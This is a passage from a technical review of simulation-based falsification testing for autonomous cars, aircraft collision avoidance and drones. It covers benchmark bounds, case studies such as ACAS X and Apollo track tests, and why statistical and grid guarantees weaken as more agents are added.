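Part-X, which had a budget of 2,000 simulations, was the only entrant to report bounds on the falsifying volume. Khandait and colleagues report its lower and upper bounds at 95% confidence but say they refrain from an in-depth analysis. The comparison below is therefore this report's reading of the published tables, and the organisers have not endorsed it.

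Random sampling provides a check, because the share of random tests that fail estimates the falsifying volume. On AT52, ten runs found ten failures in about 741 tests, or 1.3%. On CCx, six runs found a failure after 397 tests on average, and the other four used all 1,500 tests without finding one, for a total of six failures in about 8,380 tests, or 0.07%. The check assumes that both methods searched the same space, which the fixed format is meant to ensure.

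| Requirement | Random tests that failed | Part-X runs with a counterexample | Part-X's bounds on the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | none of 15,000 | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.056% |
| AT52 | 1.3% | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 |
| AT6b | 0.2% | 10 of 10 | 3.4% to 19.7% |
| AFC27 | none of 15,000 | 10 of 10, all unconfirmed | 59% to 73% |
| AFC33 | none of 15,000 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 |
| CC4 | none of 15,000 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 |
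| CCx | 0.07% | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 |

The AT1 results are consistent. Part-X found the failure after about 30 simulations and estimated the failure volume at no more than 0.056%. The random tests bound it below 0.02% by the $3/n$ rule.

The upper bound for AFC33 is zero, although FlexiFal and ForeSee each broke the requirement in all ten runs and the checker confirmed all 20 counterexamples. Both results could be correct. The smallest nonzero bounds in the table are 0.000027 and 0.000036, which suggests that the values were rounded to six decimal places. A printed zero could then be any volume below 0.0000005, and the AFC33 failures may occupy a region that small. The same could be true of CC4, which CRLFal and ForeSee each broke in eight runs.

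Rounding cannot explain the zero bounds for CCx, the requirement on all four gaps between the chasing cars. Part-X found a counterexample in every run, and the checker confirmed them. The share of random tests that failed is more than 1,000 times the largest volume that would round to zero. On AT52 the share is more than 20,000 times that volume, and the checker also confirmed Part-X's counterexamples there. Unless these zeros are printing errors, the bounds are wrong. One possible cause is that Part-X computes the bounds from Gaussian process surrogate models, which may predict safe behaviour almost everywhere even after a few tests have failed. CCx has 40 control values, which is a lot for a Gaussian process.

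Other estimates are too high. If at least 3.4% of inputs broke AT6b, a random search would find one after about 30 tests. It took 472 on average, and Part-X took 308. On AFC27, Part-X reported that most of the space fails, but 15,000 random tests all passed. The checker confirmed none of Part-X's counterexamples to AFC27 or AFC29, so Part-X may have been run with a different fuel-control model or settings from the other tools. That would also weaken the comparison for AFC33.

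In the free format, participants choose their own control points, so a counterexample from one tool may lie outside the space that another searched. The zero bound for SC in this format is still worth comparing with FReaK's ten confirmed counterexamples from 2025, because both tools used evenly spaced control points and the same smooth interpolation. The F-16 gives the clearest free-format comparison because its only inputs are three starting angles, so every tool searches the same space. Part-X found no failure and gave an upper bound of zero, while the Bayesian optimiser from the same toolbox reported a failure in all ten runs, after 123 simulations on average. The checker cannot yet confirm F-16 results.

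Khandait and colleagues write that such guarantees matter most when a search finds nothing, and encourage other tools to provide them. The published bounds are not yet reliable enough for that use. Random sampling alone gives a far weaker bound, a failure probability of at most 0.02% after 15,000 passing runs, but no confirmed counterexample in the fixed format contradicts it.

### What the benchmarks leave out

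Across the 2025 and 2026 editions, tools reported counterexamples to 29 of the 30 requirements, all except a synthetic one called SB2. A tool that finds nothing on one of those 29 has missed a failure, so the benchmarks can be used to measure how often tools miss. Someone testing a new system can't tell whether a tool that finds nothing has missed a failure, because they don't know whether there is one to find.

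If a tool misses one failure in ten on systems like the tester's, the meaning of a search that finds no failure depends on how many such systems can fail. The chance that the tested system can still fail is 9% if half of them can, and 91% if 99% of them can. Competition results don't provide this share, because the competition's systems are not a sample of those that engineers build. The tool's miss rate in the competition may not apply to the tester's system either, since it can vary even between requirements on the same system. ForeSee falsified CC1 in every run but missed CC2, a requirement on the same five cars, in every run.

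The systems are also small. In the fixed format, a test consists of three to 40 numbers, and the simulations are quick enough to run thousands of times. The inputs include no camera images, pedestrians or sentences. Nearly all the models have one controlled source of input, such as one driver's throttle and brake or one setting on a pacemaker. Even in the chasing-cars model, the test controls only one driver. The results therefore provide little evidence about failures that arise when several independent agents respond to each other.

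More realistic benchmarks are hard to obtain. Formica and colleagues note that companies typically do not share their models, and that developing and testing one cruise-control model took eight months. They conclude that studying a few systems closely with the engineers who know them is worth more than measuring success rates on many benchmarks. This argument favors a tool that depends on engineers' knowledge, but the tables partly support it. The tables show that a tool missed CC2 or SC but not why, and a tester would need to know why to judge whether the tool would miss a failure in a different system.

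## Case studies on aircraft and road vehicles

Researchers who study one system closely can trace a failure to its cause and sometimes reproduce it on the real machine. They have done this for aircraft, cars and drones, with systems ranging from research software to one about to enter wide use.

### Near collisions in ACAS X

Large airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace the established system, TCAS. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched prototypes of ACAS X for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

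The FAA supplied each prototype as a compiled program that did not reveal its internal state. The simulator combined it with models of the sensors, pilots and aircraft. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots followed every instruction exactly, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for any later one. Otherwise they flew according to a statistical model of US air traffic, built from radar data. The pilots' own manoeuvres, which the search controlled, were the only random part of a run.

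Adaptive stress testing controlled the simulator by choosing seeds for its random number generator. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator is too complicated to control every part explicitly. Every manoeuvre is still drawn from the traffic model, so one that the model produces once in a billion steps will almost never come up. Monte Carlo tree search looked for the sequence of seeds with the highest reward, which favours likely failures.

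Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters whose starting positions made a near collision likely, and found near collisions in 18 of them. With three aircraft converging on a point, they found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. They also compared the tree search with random sampling on two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time, and random sampling found no near collisions at any of the time limits they tried.

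Lee and colleagues point out that in the 82 two-aircraft encounters where the search found no near collision, either none was possible from the starting position or the search missed it. The search's 18% success rate is not the chance of a near collision in flight. In nearly six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision probability of about 0.017%, compared with 0.022% for TCAS.

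Most of the two-aircraft failures had several causes. In one, the aircraft were turning towards each other and crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the first pilot responded. That pilot then obeyed an instruction from ACAS X to climb, but was now below the other aircraft and so climbed towards it. ACAS X reversed the instruction too late.

The three-aircraft searches exposed a fault in how the aircraft coordinate. The aircraft exchange messages in pairs to settle which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they fly around it. In the failing runs, all three received conflicting messages, so all three were instructed to stay level and none moved out of the way.

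The developers already knew about this fault, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it. Its rediscovery is good evidence that the search can find real faults. Other findings involved a trade-off. Giving instructions earlier would prevent some near collisions caused by sudden manoeuvres, but would also produce more unnecessary alerts. Lee and colleagues reported their results to the development team and say the results contributed to the case for certification. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

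### Failures that are unavoidable or implausible

Many of the near collisions required unusual manoeuvres. In some, a pilot did the opposite of the instruction for several seconds before obeying it. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before giving an instruction, and the simulator did not model the effect of those warnings.

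Some failures may be impossible to prevent. In one three-aircraft run, an aircraft was caught between one below and another descending from above, and it is unclear whether any instruction would have helped. Lee and colleagues give a similar example for roads, where an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment. Such a collision is a valid counterexample to "never collide", but it doesn't reveal anything an engineer could fix.

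One remedy is to make the search prefer likely inputs. Corso and colleagues describe a version that minimises

$$c(x)-\lambda\,p(x),$$

where $c$ is a safety score such as robustness, $p$ is the probability density of the input, and the tester chooses $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too small, the search still returns bizarre failures. If it is too large, the search settles on ordinary driving that never fails.

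The ACAS X study also favoured likely runs. Its ranking clearly separated two near collisions, which had probability densities of $2.7\times10^{-4}$ and $1.7\times10^{-19}$. But the more likely one involved an aircraft turning while climbing very fast, which Lee and colleagues still call very rare in practice. If all of a system's failures are rare, a search that favours likely runs can still find only rare ones.

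Another remedy is to restrict what other road users may do. Corso and colleagues cite a method that penalises simulated drivers for breaking traffic laws. The remaining failures are harder to blame on other drivers. However, real drivers run red lights, and a search with this penalty may miss a failure that occurs only when one does. If the search finds no failures, that result applies mainly to law-abiding traffic.

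A tester can also start from a real flight. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes Surrealist, a tool that takes the log of a real drone flight and adjusts simulated obstacles until the simulation reproduces the flight. It then varies the obstacles to make the flight harder, though these variations may be less realistic than the original flight.

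To check whether a failure was avoidable, a tester can give the same situation to a different system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel on 2,700 two-aircraft encounters. Their search for runs in which only ACAS X failed found 28, from 10 starting positions, and their search for runs in which only TCAS failed found 39, from 22. The other system's success suggests that the near collision was avoidable. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the same random seed can lead to different manoeuvres once the two systems give different instructions.

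### From a simulated junction to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests with a real car, a Lincoln running Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo. The simulator contained a detailed copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California.

In every test, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated, and walked on. The tests differed in when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated. The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian's. Fremont and colleagues drew 1,294 tests at random, and in simulation the car broke this requirement in about 2% of them.

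Seven tests were chosen for the track, where a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. F1 and F2 had failed in simulation. M1, M2 and M3 had passed but lay close to failing tests. S1 and S2 had passed, and so had the tests near them. Each margin in the table is the smallest distance between the centres, minus 2.5 m.

| Test | Margin in simulation (m) | Track runs | Track runs that failed | Lowest margin on the track (m) |
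|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.27 | 4 | 2 | −0.44 |
| F2 | −0.59 | 4 | 3 | −0.92 |
| M1 | +1.55 | 2 | 0 | +4.70 |
| M2 | +2.28 | 5 | 0 | +0.90 |
| M3 | +3.35 | 3 | 1 | −0.56 |
| S1 | +2.95 | 3 | 0 | +0.29 |
| S2 | +3.45 | 2 | 0 | +3.86 |

Scenarios that failed in simulation also failed in five of eight track runs (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Scenarios that passed in simulation also passed in 14 of 15 track runs (93.3%).

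The 93.3% matters more for a safety claim, even though it looks like the better result, because such a claim relies on simulated passes. If a simulated pass is really a failure, the danger goes unnoticed, whereas a simulated failure that doesn't recur only wastes some of the team's time on the track.

The 1,294 simulated tests also included far more passes (about 1,268) than failures (about 26). If the track results applied to all of them, about 16 of the simulated failures and 85 of the simulated passes would be real failures, so the simulator would have missed about five out of every six real failures. The true share missed is probably lower, because Fremont and colleagues picked three of the five passing tests from near the failures. All five runs of S1 and S2 passed, but five passes alone cannot rule out a failure rate of 45%.

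M3 shows the risk of relying on robustness alone. Its simulated margin was the second largest of the seven, and larger than S1's. Yet in one track run the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, centre to centre, which Fremont and colleagues call a very near miss. They had classed M3 as marginal because of the failures near it, and in this case those failures predicted the track result better than M3's own simulated margin did.

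To measure the gap between simulation and reality, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the pedestrian's actual timing from the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which is the worst mismatch in position or timing. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while repeated simulations differed from each other by 1 to 4. The reasoning behind the Segway bound requires a simulated pass to have a larger margin than the simulator's error, which here is at least 5 m. None of the seven tests had a margin above 3.45 m. The researchers conclude that their simulator is not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

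Some of the mismatch came from the simulator, where the car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope poorly. Some came from the track, where a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Apollo also behaved differently in repeated simulations of the same test, so part of the mismatch may be ordinary variation between runs.

The track runs also helped explain the failures. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Before the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. But the track testing was labor-intensive, with eight people needing half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

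### Repeating tests in a better simulator

A cheaper check is to repeat a test in a more detailed simulator. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SimFusion* with two systems that research teams use on real vehicles: Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and FrenetiX, which plans a car's path. Their fast simulators gave the software the exact positions of other road users and simplified the car's motion. Their detailed simulators modelled the physics more closely and, for Autoware Mini, also simulated the laser sensor.

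Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, mostly because both simulators reported a pass. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. The paper states that the fast simulators missed failures more often than they raised false alarms, but the precision and recall figures in its footnote imply the opposite. Those figures also imply that the two agreement rates are swapped. The study shows that both errors occur, but it is unclear which is more common.

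A search run only in a fast simulator can miss failures that are easy to find in a detailed one. In one set of tests, a slower car cut in front of the car running Autoware Mini. Six searches in the fast simulator ran 3,675 tests and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. Six searches in the detailed simulator found 772 failures in 1,920 tests.

Sorokin and colleagues' method trains a classifier to predict whether a fast simulator and a detailed one will agree on a scenario. The method uses the fast simulator when agreement looks likely and the detailed one otherwise. On average, it found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as searching only in the detailed simulator, with 31% fewer detailed simulations.

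They then took a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator and repeated them in the detailed one. Of these, 20% failed in the emergency-braking scenario and 16% failed for FrenetiX. The tests came from a search for dangerous situations, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary driving. But they show why a tester needs to repeat a sample of the passes as well as the failures. Repeating only the failures removes false alarms but leaves every missed failure in place. Even with both checks, the detailed simulator may not match the real car's behaviour.

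### Thousands of crashes with the same cause

In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) searched for ways a malicious driver could make other cars crash. In their simulation, the attacker drove the first of four cars in a single lane, and the other three used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The attacker succeeded if two of the followers collided and nobody hit the attacker. They chose the attacker's throttle or brake setting at six-second intervals and connected the settings with a smooth curve.

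The searches covered target gaps from 3 to 15 m and speeds of 20, 25 and 30 m/s, with 100 simulations for each combination. Bayesian optimisation produced 1,594 successful attacks when the cars started from rest and 1,840 when they were already at speed. The cross-entropy method produced 369 and 869, respectively.

The 4,672 crashes came from fewer distinct faults. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues grouped the attacks that Bayesian optimisation found from rest at 25 m/s with a 7 m gap. The attacks fell into two groups that began almost identically. In both, the attacker braked at once, accelerated fully after about six seconds, and braked hard at about 12 seconds. The followers sped up to close the gap and could not all stop in time. Bayesian optimisation concentrates on inputs like those that have already worked, so its larger total partly reflects repeated discoveries of the same fault. Counting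 distinct causes would be a better way to compare the two methods.

The gaps were also much shorter than the two seconds drivers are often advised to leave. At 25 m/s, a car 7 m behind another is 0.28 seconds behind it. The researchers wrote the cruise controller themselves, so the results do not show that any commercial car has this weakness. They recommend a gap of at least 11 m, where the attacks were least successful.

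Likelihood weighting would be a mistake in this setting because an attacker chooses a manoeuvre for its effect, regardless of how rarely other drivers perform it. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues add that an attack on one automated car could work on every car with the same software.

Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested Drone Response, their own research group's system for search-and-rescue drones. They listed hazards, such as a human pilot taking control at a bad moment, and sampled variations in timing and conditions instead of minimising a robustness score. They simulated 11,160 flights over 248 hours, and 77 failed. By grouping similar failures and running more tests around them, they reduced the 77 failures to 11 cases with separate causes.

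Eight of the cases were real faults. In one, the drone did not respond when a human pilot tried to take control during take-off, because the command worked only once the drone had entered a particular flight mode. This happened in all 20 runs when the pilot switched modes within the first second, in 65% of runs between one and five seconds, and never after that. The other three cases were mistakes in the program that judged the tests, which did not account for the autopilot treating two differently named modes as the same.

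The developers had found only one of the eight faults in 18 months of ordinary testing, which included thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. The researchers also tried six of the faults on a real drone, and four recurred. These results strongly support adding this kind of test to a normal testing programme, but Chambers and colleagues state that their method is not guaranteed to find every failure.

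*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes a contest in which tools place obstacles in a drone's path. The score depends on how close the drone comes to an obstacle and how much the tests differ from one another. Rewarding variety discourages repeated submissions of the same crash, but two very different layouts can still expose the same bug.

### Searches that nobody publishes

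All of these studies found failures, as expected. Researchers need failures to show that a new search method works, and a search that finds none may never be published. If 20 teams each searched a different system and only the four that found a failure published, readers would see a success rate of 100% when the true rate was 20%. Companies have a different reason to be selective, since publishing a failure could harm their own product.

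Published case studies are therefore good evidence that particular faults exist but poor evidence of how often searches find them. It helps to report unsuccessful searches too, as Lee and colleagues did for the 82 encounters in which they found no near collision. A developer who wants to cite a search that found no failures as evidence of safety could also announce the software version, input range and number of tests in advance, and publish the result whatever it is.

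## Why guarantees weaken as agents are added

The coordination fault in ACAS X required three aircraft, each receiving conflicting messages from the other two, so a search limited to two aircraft could not have found it. Testing more agents (cars, aircraft, robots or programs that make their own decisions) can reveal such failures, but it also makes guarantees harder to obtain. Part of the difficulty is mathematical and would remain even with perfect simulators. The rest comes from how simulators and robot software currently work, and engineers can reduce it.

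### Covering every combination

Suppose the tester in the car-following example controls several cars around the self-driving car, with six control points for each. With one controlled car, the grid proof divided each axis into six intervals and took 46,656 tests. At the same resolution, two cars take $6^{12}$, or about 2.2 billion tests, and three take $6^{18}$, or about 100 trillion, which would last about 190 million years at a minute per test.

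Even that may be too few, because the Lipschitz constant may be larger than 20 when all 18 control points change together. If each car alone could change the smallest gap by up to $20\delta$, three cars together could change it by up to $60\delta$. The grid would then need 18 intervals on each axis, or about $4\times10^{22}$ tests.

No choice of tests avoids this growth for a system with a slim margin everywhere, so it is a theoretical limit. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes similar growth in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error at once. If each of $N$ agents has ten possible actions, there are $10^N$ combinations at every step.

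Extra agents can increase the number of tests needed even if the tester controls only one of them. Suppose ten self-driving cars follow one lead car in a line, and each exaggerates changes in the gap ahead by 20%. A disturbance is then about 5.2 times as large in the last gap as in the first ($1.2^9$). To cover the last gap with the same margin as the first, the grid must be 5.2 times finer on each of the lead car's six axes, which takes about 19,000 times as many tests.

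### How many agents a failure needs

For random search, what counts is the falsifying volume. Suppose a failure occurs whenever $k$ particular cars each have all six control points in a particular tenth of the range, whatever the other cars do. Its volume is $10^{-6k}$, so a failure that needs one particular car has a volume of one in a million whether the fleet has two cars or a thousand. If any $k$ of the $n$ cars can cause the failure, the volume is about

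$$\binom{n}{k}\,10^{-6k}.$$

The table applies this to ten cars. The last column gives the average time to find a failure, at one simulation per second, if any group of that size can cause it.

| Cars needed | Volume for one particular group | Possible groups | Volume for any group | Average search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-6}$ | 10 | $10^{-5}$ | 28 hours |
| 2 | $10^{-12}$ | 45 | $4.5\times10^{-11}$ | 700 years |
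| 3 | $10^{-18}$ | 120 | $1.2\times10^{-16}$ | 260 million years |
| 10 | $10^{-60}$ | 1 | $10^{-60}$ | $3\times10^{52}$ years |

Adding cars can make some failures easier to find. A hundred cars form 4,950 pairs, so if a simulation still takes a second, the average search for a two-car failure falls from 700 years to about six. If each simulation takes ten times as long, the search takes about 64 years. But if the simulator has to compute the interaction between every pair of cars, each simulation takes about 110 times as long, and the search is back to about 700 years.

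These volumes are tiny because the example constrains all six values for every car involved. If only two of each car's values matter, a failure that any of the 45 pairs can cause has a volume of about 0.45%, and random search finds it in about four minutes. The total number of tightly constrained values therefore matters more than the number of agents, although the two often rise together.

A guided search needs far fewer tests if robustness drops when the first car has the right pattern and again when the second does. The search can find the first pattern in about a million tests, keep it, and find the second in about a million more, for a total of about two million instead of a trillion. But if the first car's pattern has no effect on robustness until the second car also has its own, the search can't tell when it has found the first one.

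### Statistical bounds and joint behaviour

The $3/n$ rule does not depend on the number of agents, so 2,995 passes give the same 0.1% bound for ten cars as for one. Statistical bounds are therefore the most useful guarantee for large groups, but the tester needs a distribution that describes how the agents behave together.

Suppose each of ten drivers brakes hard in a given five-second block on 1% of trips. If the tester samples the drivers independently, all ten brake hard together with probability $10^{-20}$. On a real road, debris might make all ten brake hard together on one trip in 1,000. The simulated tests would almost certainly never include this case, and their bound would not cover it. Recordings of individual drivers cannot correct this, because they don't show how often several drivers react to the same event.

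### Obstacles that make a complete search useless in practice

Asymptotic completeness concerns the number of tests, so slower simulations don't break it, but they do reduce how many tests can be run in a given time. When agents run on language models, the computation needed for each simulation can rise quickly as agents are added. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026) describes a simulated fire with one to five such agents. The number of tokens rose drastically with the number of agents. With three or more, it also jumped at particular moments, probably because several agents had to replan at once. The paper concludes that its implementation has limited scalability.

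Group requirements can also be hard to turn into a useful robustness value. If ten cars must all stay at least 5 m apart, robustness depends only on the closest of the 45 pairs, so it usually gives the search no information about the other eight cars. An average can hide a single car's failure. If one car in a hundred gets stuck and the rest keep moving at the same speed, the average speed falls by only 1%.

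Some requirements have no ready-made measure of robustness, so one has to be invented. A group of drones can stay in contact even if two of them are far apart, because others can relay their messages. One possible robustness value is the amount by which the drones' radio range exceeds the shortest range that would keep the group connected. A rule that automated sellers must not collude to raise prices is harder to measure, because a single run does not show what the prices would have been without collusion.

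Uniform random sampling doesn't need a slope to guide it, so it remains complete as long as the tester can tell whether each run passed. If the tester checks a substitute for the real requirement, such as a fixed limit on prices, the search is complete only for violations of the substitute.

### Obstacles that break the conditions for completeness

Many robots run on ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), in which separate programs exchange messages without waiting for each other. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same inputs can therefore produce different behaviour on different runs or machines. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) traces the variation to execution times, network delays, when each timer starts, and the order in which programs handle messages. If ten agents each send a message at about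 the same time, the messages can arrive in about 3.6 million different orders.

Suppose a failure occurs only if the lead car's braking message arrives last. Random search will eventually find it if this order has at least some fixed chance of occurring in each test. But if the test computer always delivers that message first, the dangerous order is outside the search space and the search will never find the failure, even though a slower network on the road might sometimes deliver it last.

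Variable timing also undermines grid proofs and tree searches that replay old disturbances, just as uncontrolled sensor noise does.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured how much repeated runs differ in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine. They ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times at various levels of computer load. When only pedestrians were present, their positions were almost identical in every run. When a car hit a pedestrian, the standard deviation of one road user's position reached 59 cm. The standard deviation stayed below 1 cm in every scenario when the load was at most 75% and data from after a collision was excluded. The extra load was artificial, but simulating more vehicles also uses more computing power.

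Repeating a scenario a few times may not reveal that its outcome varies. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs matched almost perfectly and three differed by more than about 10 cm. A tester who repeated that scenario only 100 times would have had about a 74% chance of seeing no such difference. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA might pass on one run and fail on another. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns that a search in a single simulator may favour such unreliable tests.

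CARLA can also place fewer pedestrians and vehicles in a scene than the tester requested, and it does not record how many it placed, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). A tester who requests ten cars might unknowingly get eight, and repeating the test with eight cars cannot produce a failure that requires ten.

Engineers can largely remove the timing problem. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) recommends that agents get the time and all random numbers from the simulator, so that runs with the same seed produce the same events. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes a simulator that runs several interacting flight programs in one fixed order, with communication delays and noisy sensors. Its developers regularly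 compared repeated runs and once, in December 2023, found that the results were no longer identical.

A fixed order, like a fixed random seed, hides failures that occur only in a different order. Testers can search for these failures by making the order one of the inputs, or engineers can prevent them by making the deployed agents keep to the same order as the simulated ones. Huang and colleagues' scheme, in which each program reads its inputs and writes its outputs at set times, would keep the order the same if the real robots also used it.

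Agents that keep learning between tests can break another condition, because the falsifying volume may shrink too quickly for random search to be guaranteed to find a failure. For example, if the agents learn to avoid collisions and the volume at test $k$ is $1/(1000k^2)$, random search has less than a 0.2% chance of ever finding a failure, even if it runs forever.

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* notes that adding agents makes the system's behaviour less stable over time. Each agent has to adapt to others that are also changing. The tester can keep the system from changing between runs by restoring the same saved agents before each one, but the results then apply only to those versions. If ten deployed agents keep learning separately and each might be at any of 100 stages of training, there are $10^{20}$ possible teams.

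Agents that respond to each other without learning do not violate the conditions, because their programs stay fixed and they are part of the system under test. But they make the search harder to steer, because the tester cannot hold a car in a dangerous position if its program moves it away.

### Splitting a scene into pairs

One way to search a large scene is to study the interactions between two vehicles at a time. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, did this for a self-driving car turning left onto a two-lane road. In their simplified model, each vehicle could be in any of 900 states, each a combination of position, speed, lane and turn signal. Two vehicles have 810,000 joint states, which a computer can work through, but five vehicles have about $6\times10^{14}$.

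Their method first calculates $v(s)$, the probability that the self-driving car will crash if it starts from state $s$. It works backwards from the collisions, a technique called dynamic programming. It then chooses each disturbance $x$ with probability

$$\pi(x\mid s)=\frac{p(x\mid s)\,v(s')}{v(s)},$$

where $p(x\mid s)$ is the disturbance's probability in the traffic model and $s'$ is the state it leads to. If $v$ were exact, this would be the ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling, which produces only failures.

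For a scene with four other cars, the method solves four problems, each with the self-driving car and one other car. A neural network then estimates the probability of a crash in the whole scene as a weighted sum of the four answers and an estimate of its own. It learns the weights, which vary with the state, from runs of the full simulation. Corso and colleagues explain in their survey that simpler ways of combining the answers, such as taking the mean or the maximum, may not capture how several cars act together.

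Each of the other cars had seven possible disturbances at every step, including doing nothing, braking harder and switching its turn signal. Four cars therefore had $7^4=2{,}401$ combinations per step. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer reduced this to 28 by letting only one car be disturbed per step. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a crash.

| Method | One other car | Four other cars |
|---|---|---|
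| Sampling from the traffic model | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| Treating all disturbances as equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | 0.27% |
| Dynamic programming, with pairs for four cars | 16.7% | 22.2% |

The first row estimates how often crashes occur under the traffic model, and the other rows show how well each method finds them. With four other cars, the pairwise method found about 80 times as many crashes per run as the cross-entropy method. It found only about seven times as many as the method that treats all disturbances as equally likely, but the crashes it found were much more probable. The rates exclude the simulations used to train the network.

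Letting only one car act at a time limits which failures the search is guaranteed to find. The network's estimate never reaches zero, so every permitted sequence of disturbances has some chance of being tried, and a search that ran forever would find any failure that such a sequence can cause. But it would never find a failure that requires two cars to act in the same step. Two cars can still brake in alternate steps of 0.18 seconds, but each car then gets only half as much extra braking. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer acknowledge that the restriction reduces the complexity of the failures their method can find.

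The illustrated crash needed only one misleading driver, who signalled a turn and then went straight. Pairwise analysis handles this kind of failure best. If a crash needs precise actions from three cars, none of the four pairwise analyses will find it, and the network can learn about it only if it happens during training. The experiment is good evidence that the method finds crashes quickly in a five-car scene, but its crash rates do not show how many of those crashes needed actions from several cars.

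### Splitting a system or a journey into parts

Compositional methods analyse parts of a problem separately and combine the results. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) separate an emergency braking system's image classifier from the rest of the car. They simulate the car with a classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. Starting speeds and distances that are safe only with the perfect classifier form a region of uncertainty, where the real classifier's mistakes could cause a crash.

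The method then looks for images in this region that the real classifier gets wrong, and checks whether those mistakes make the whole system fail. In Dreossi and colleagues' example, an image has 1.8 million colour values, but the search varies only the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. The tester must be able to replace the classifier, so the system is not a complete black box. They say that one cannot expect to prove such systems correct.

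The two extreme classifiers are less useful with several agents. Suppose two self-driving cars approach a red light, one behind the other, and must stay 5 m apart. If both classifiers are perfect, both cars stop safely. If both are always wrong, neither car brakes and the gap stays the same. But if only the rear car's classifier is wrong, the front car stops and the rear car hits it. The tester would have to try every combination of right and wrong classifiers (1,024 for ten cars), and would still miss classifiers that are wrong only some of the time.

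*Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) instead divides a journey into stages: a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve. It simulates each stage 1,000 times and combines the results to estimate how often a car would meet a requirement on seven longer journeys. For a rule against driving too slowly for too long, the estimates were within 5.4 percentage points of those from simulating the full journeys. The largest reported error for any requirement was 11.6 points.

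That error came from the boundaries between stages. A car that has just driven along the straight road can enter the intersection in a different state from a car whose simulation starts there. Pomalapally and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to simulations whose starting states resemble the states in which cars leave the previous stage. The correction works only if the two sets of states overlap, and the researchers warn that their method of estimating it may do badly when there are many variables. With ten cars, the positions and speeds alone are 20 variables.

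*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also divides journeys into stages and derives an upper bound on the probability of an error when they can occur in any order. These methods avoid repeating work on long journeys, but each stage still includes all the agents that interact in it.

### Identical agents and separate models

If agents are identical, swapping two of them along with their starting positions gives the same test. Three interchangeable cars can be arranged in six ways, so the tester can skip about five of every six grid tests, which reduces the total from 100 trillion to 17 trillion. Adding the $n$th car multiplies the number of tests by about 46,656, and symmetry divides it by only $n$, so the total still grows almost as fast as it would without symmetry. Ten interchangeable cars need about $10^{40}$ tests.

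Symmetry helps more when the tester has a model of each agent. In *Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations*, Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues (2019) verify the safety of aircraft that fly through a series of waypoints. They calculate which positions an aircraft can reach on one leg of its route, store the answer, and reuse it for similar legs by changing the coordinates. This reduced computing time by up to 66%.

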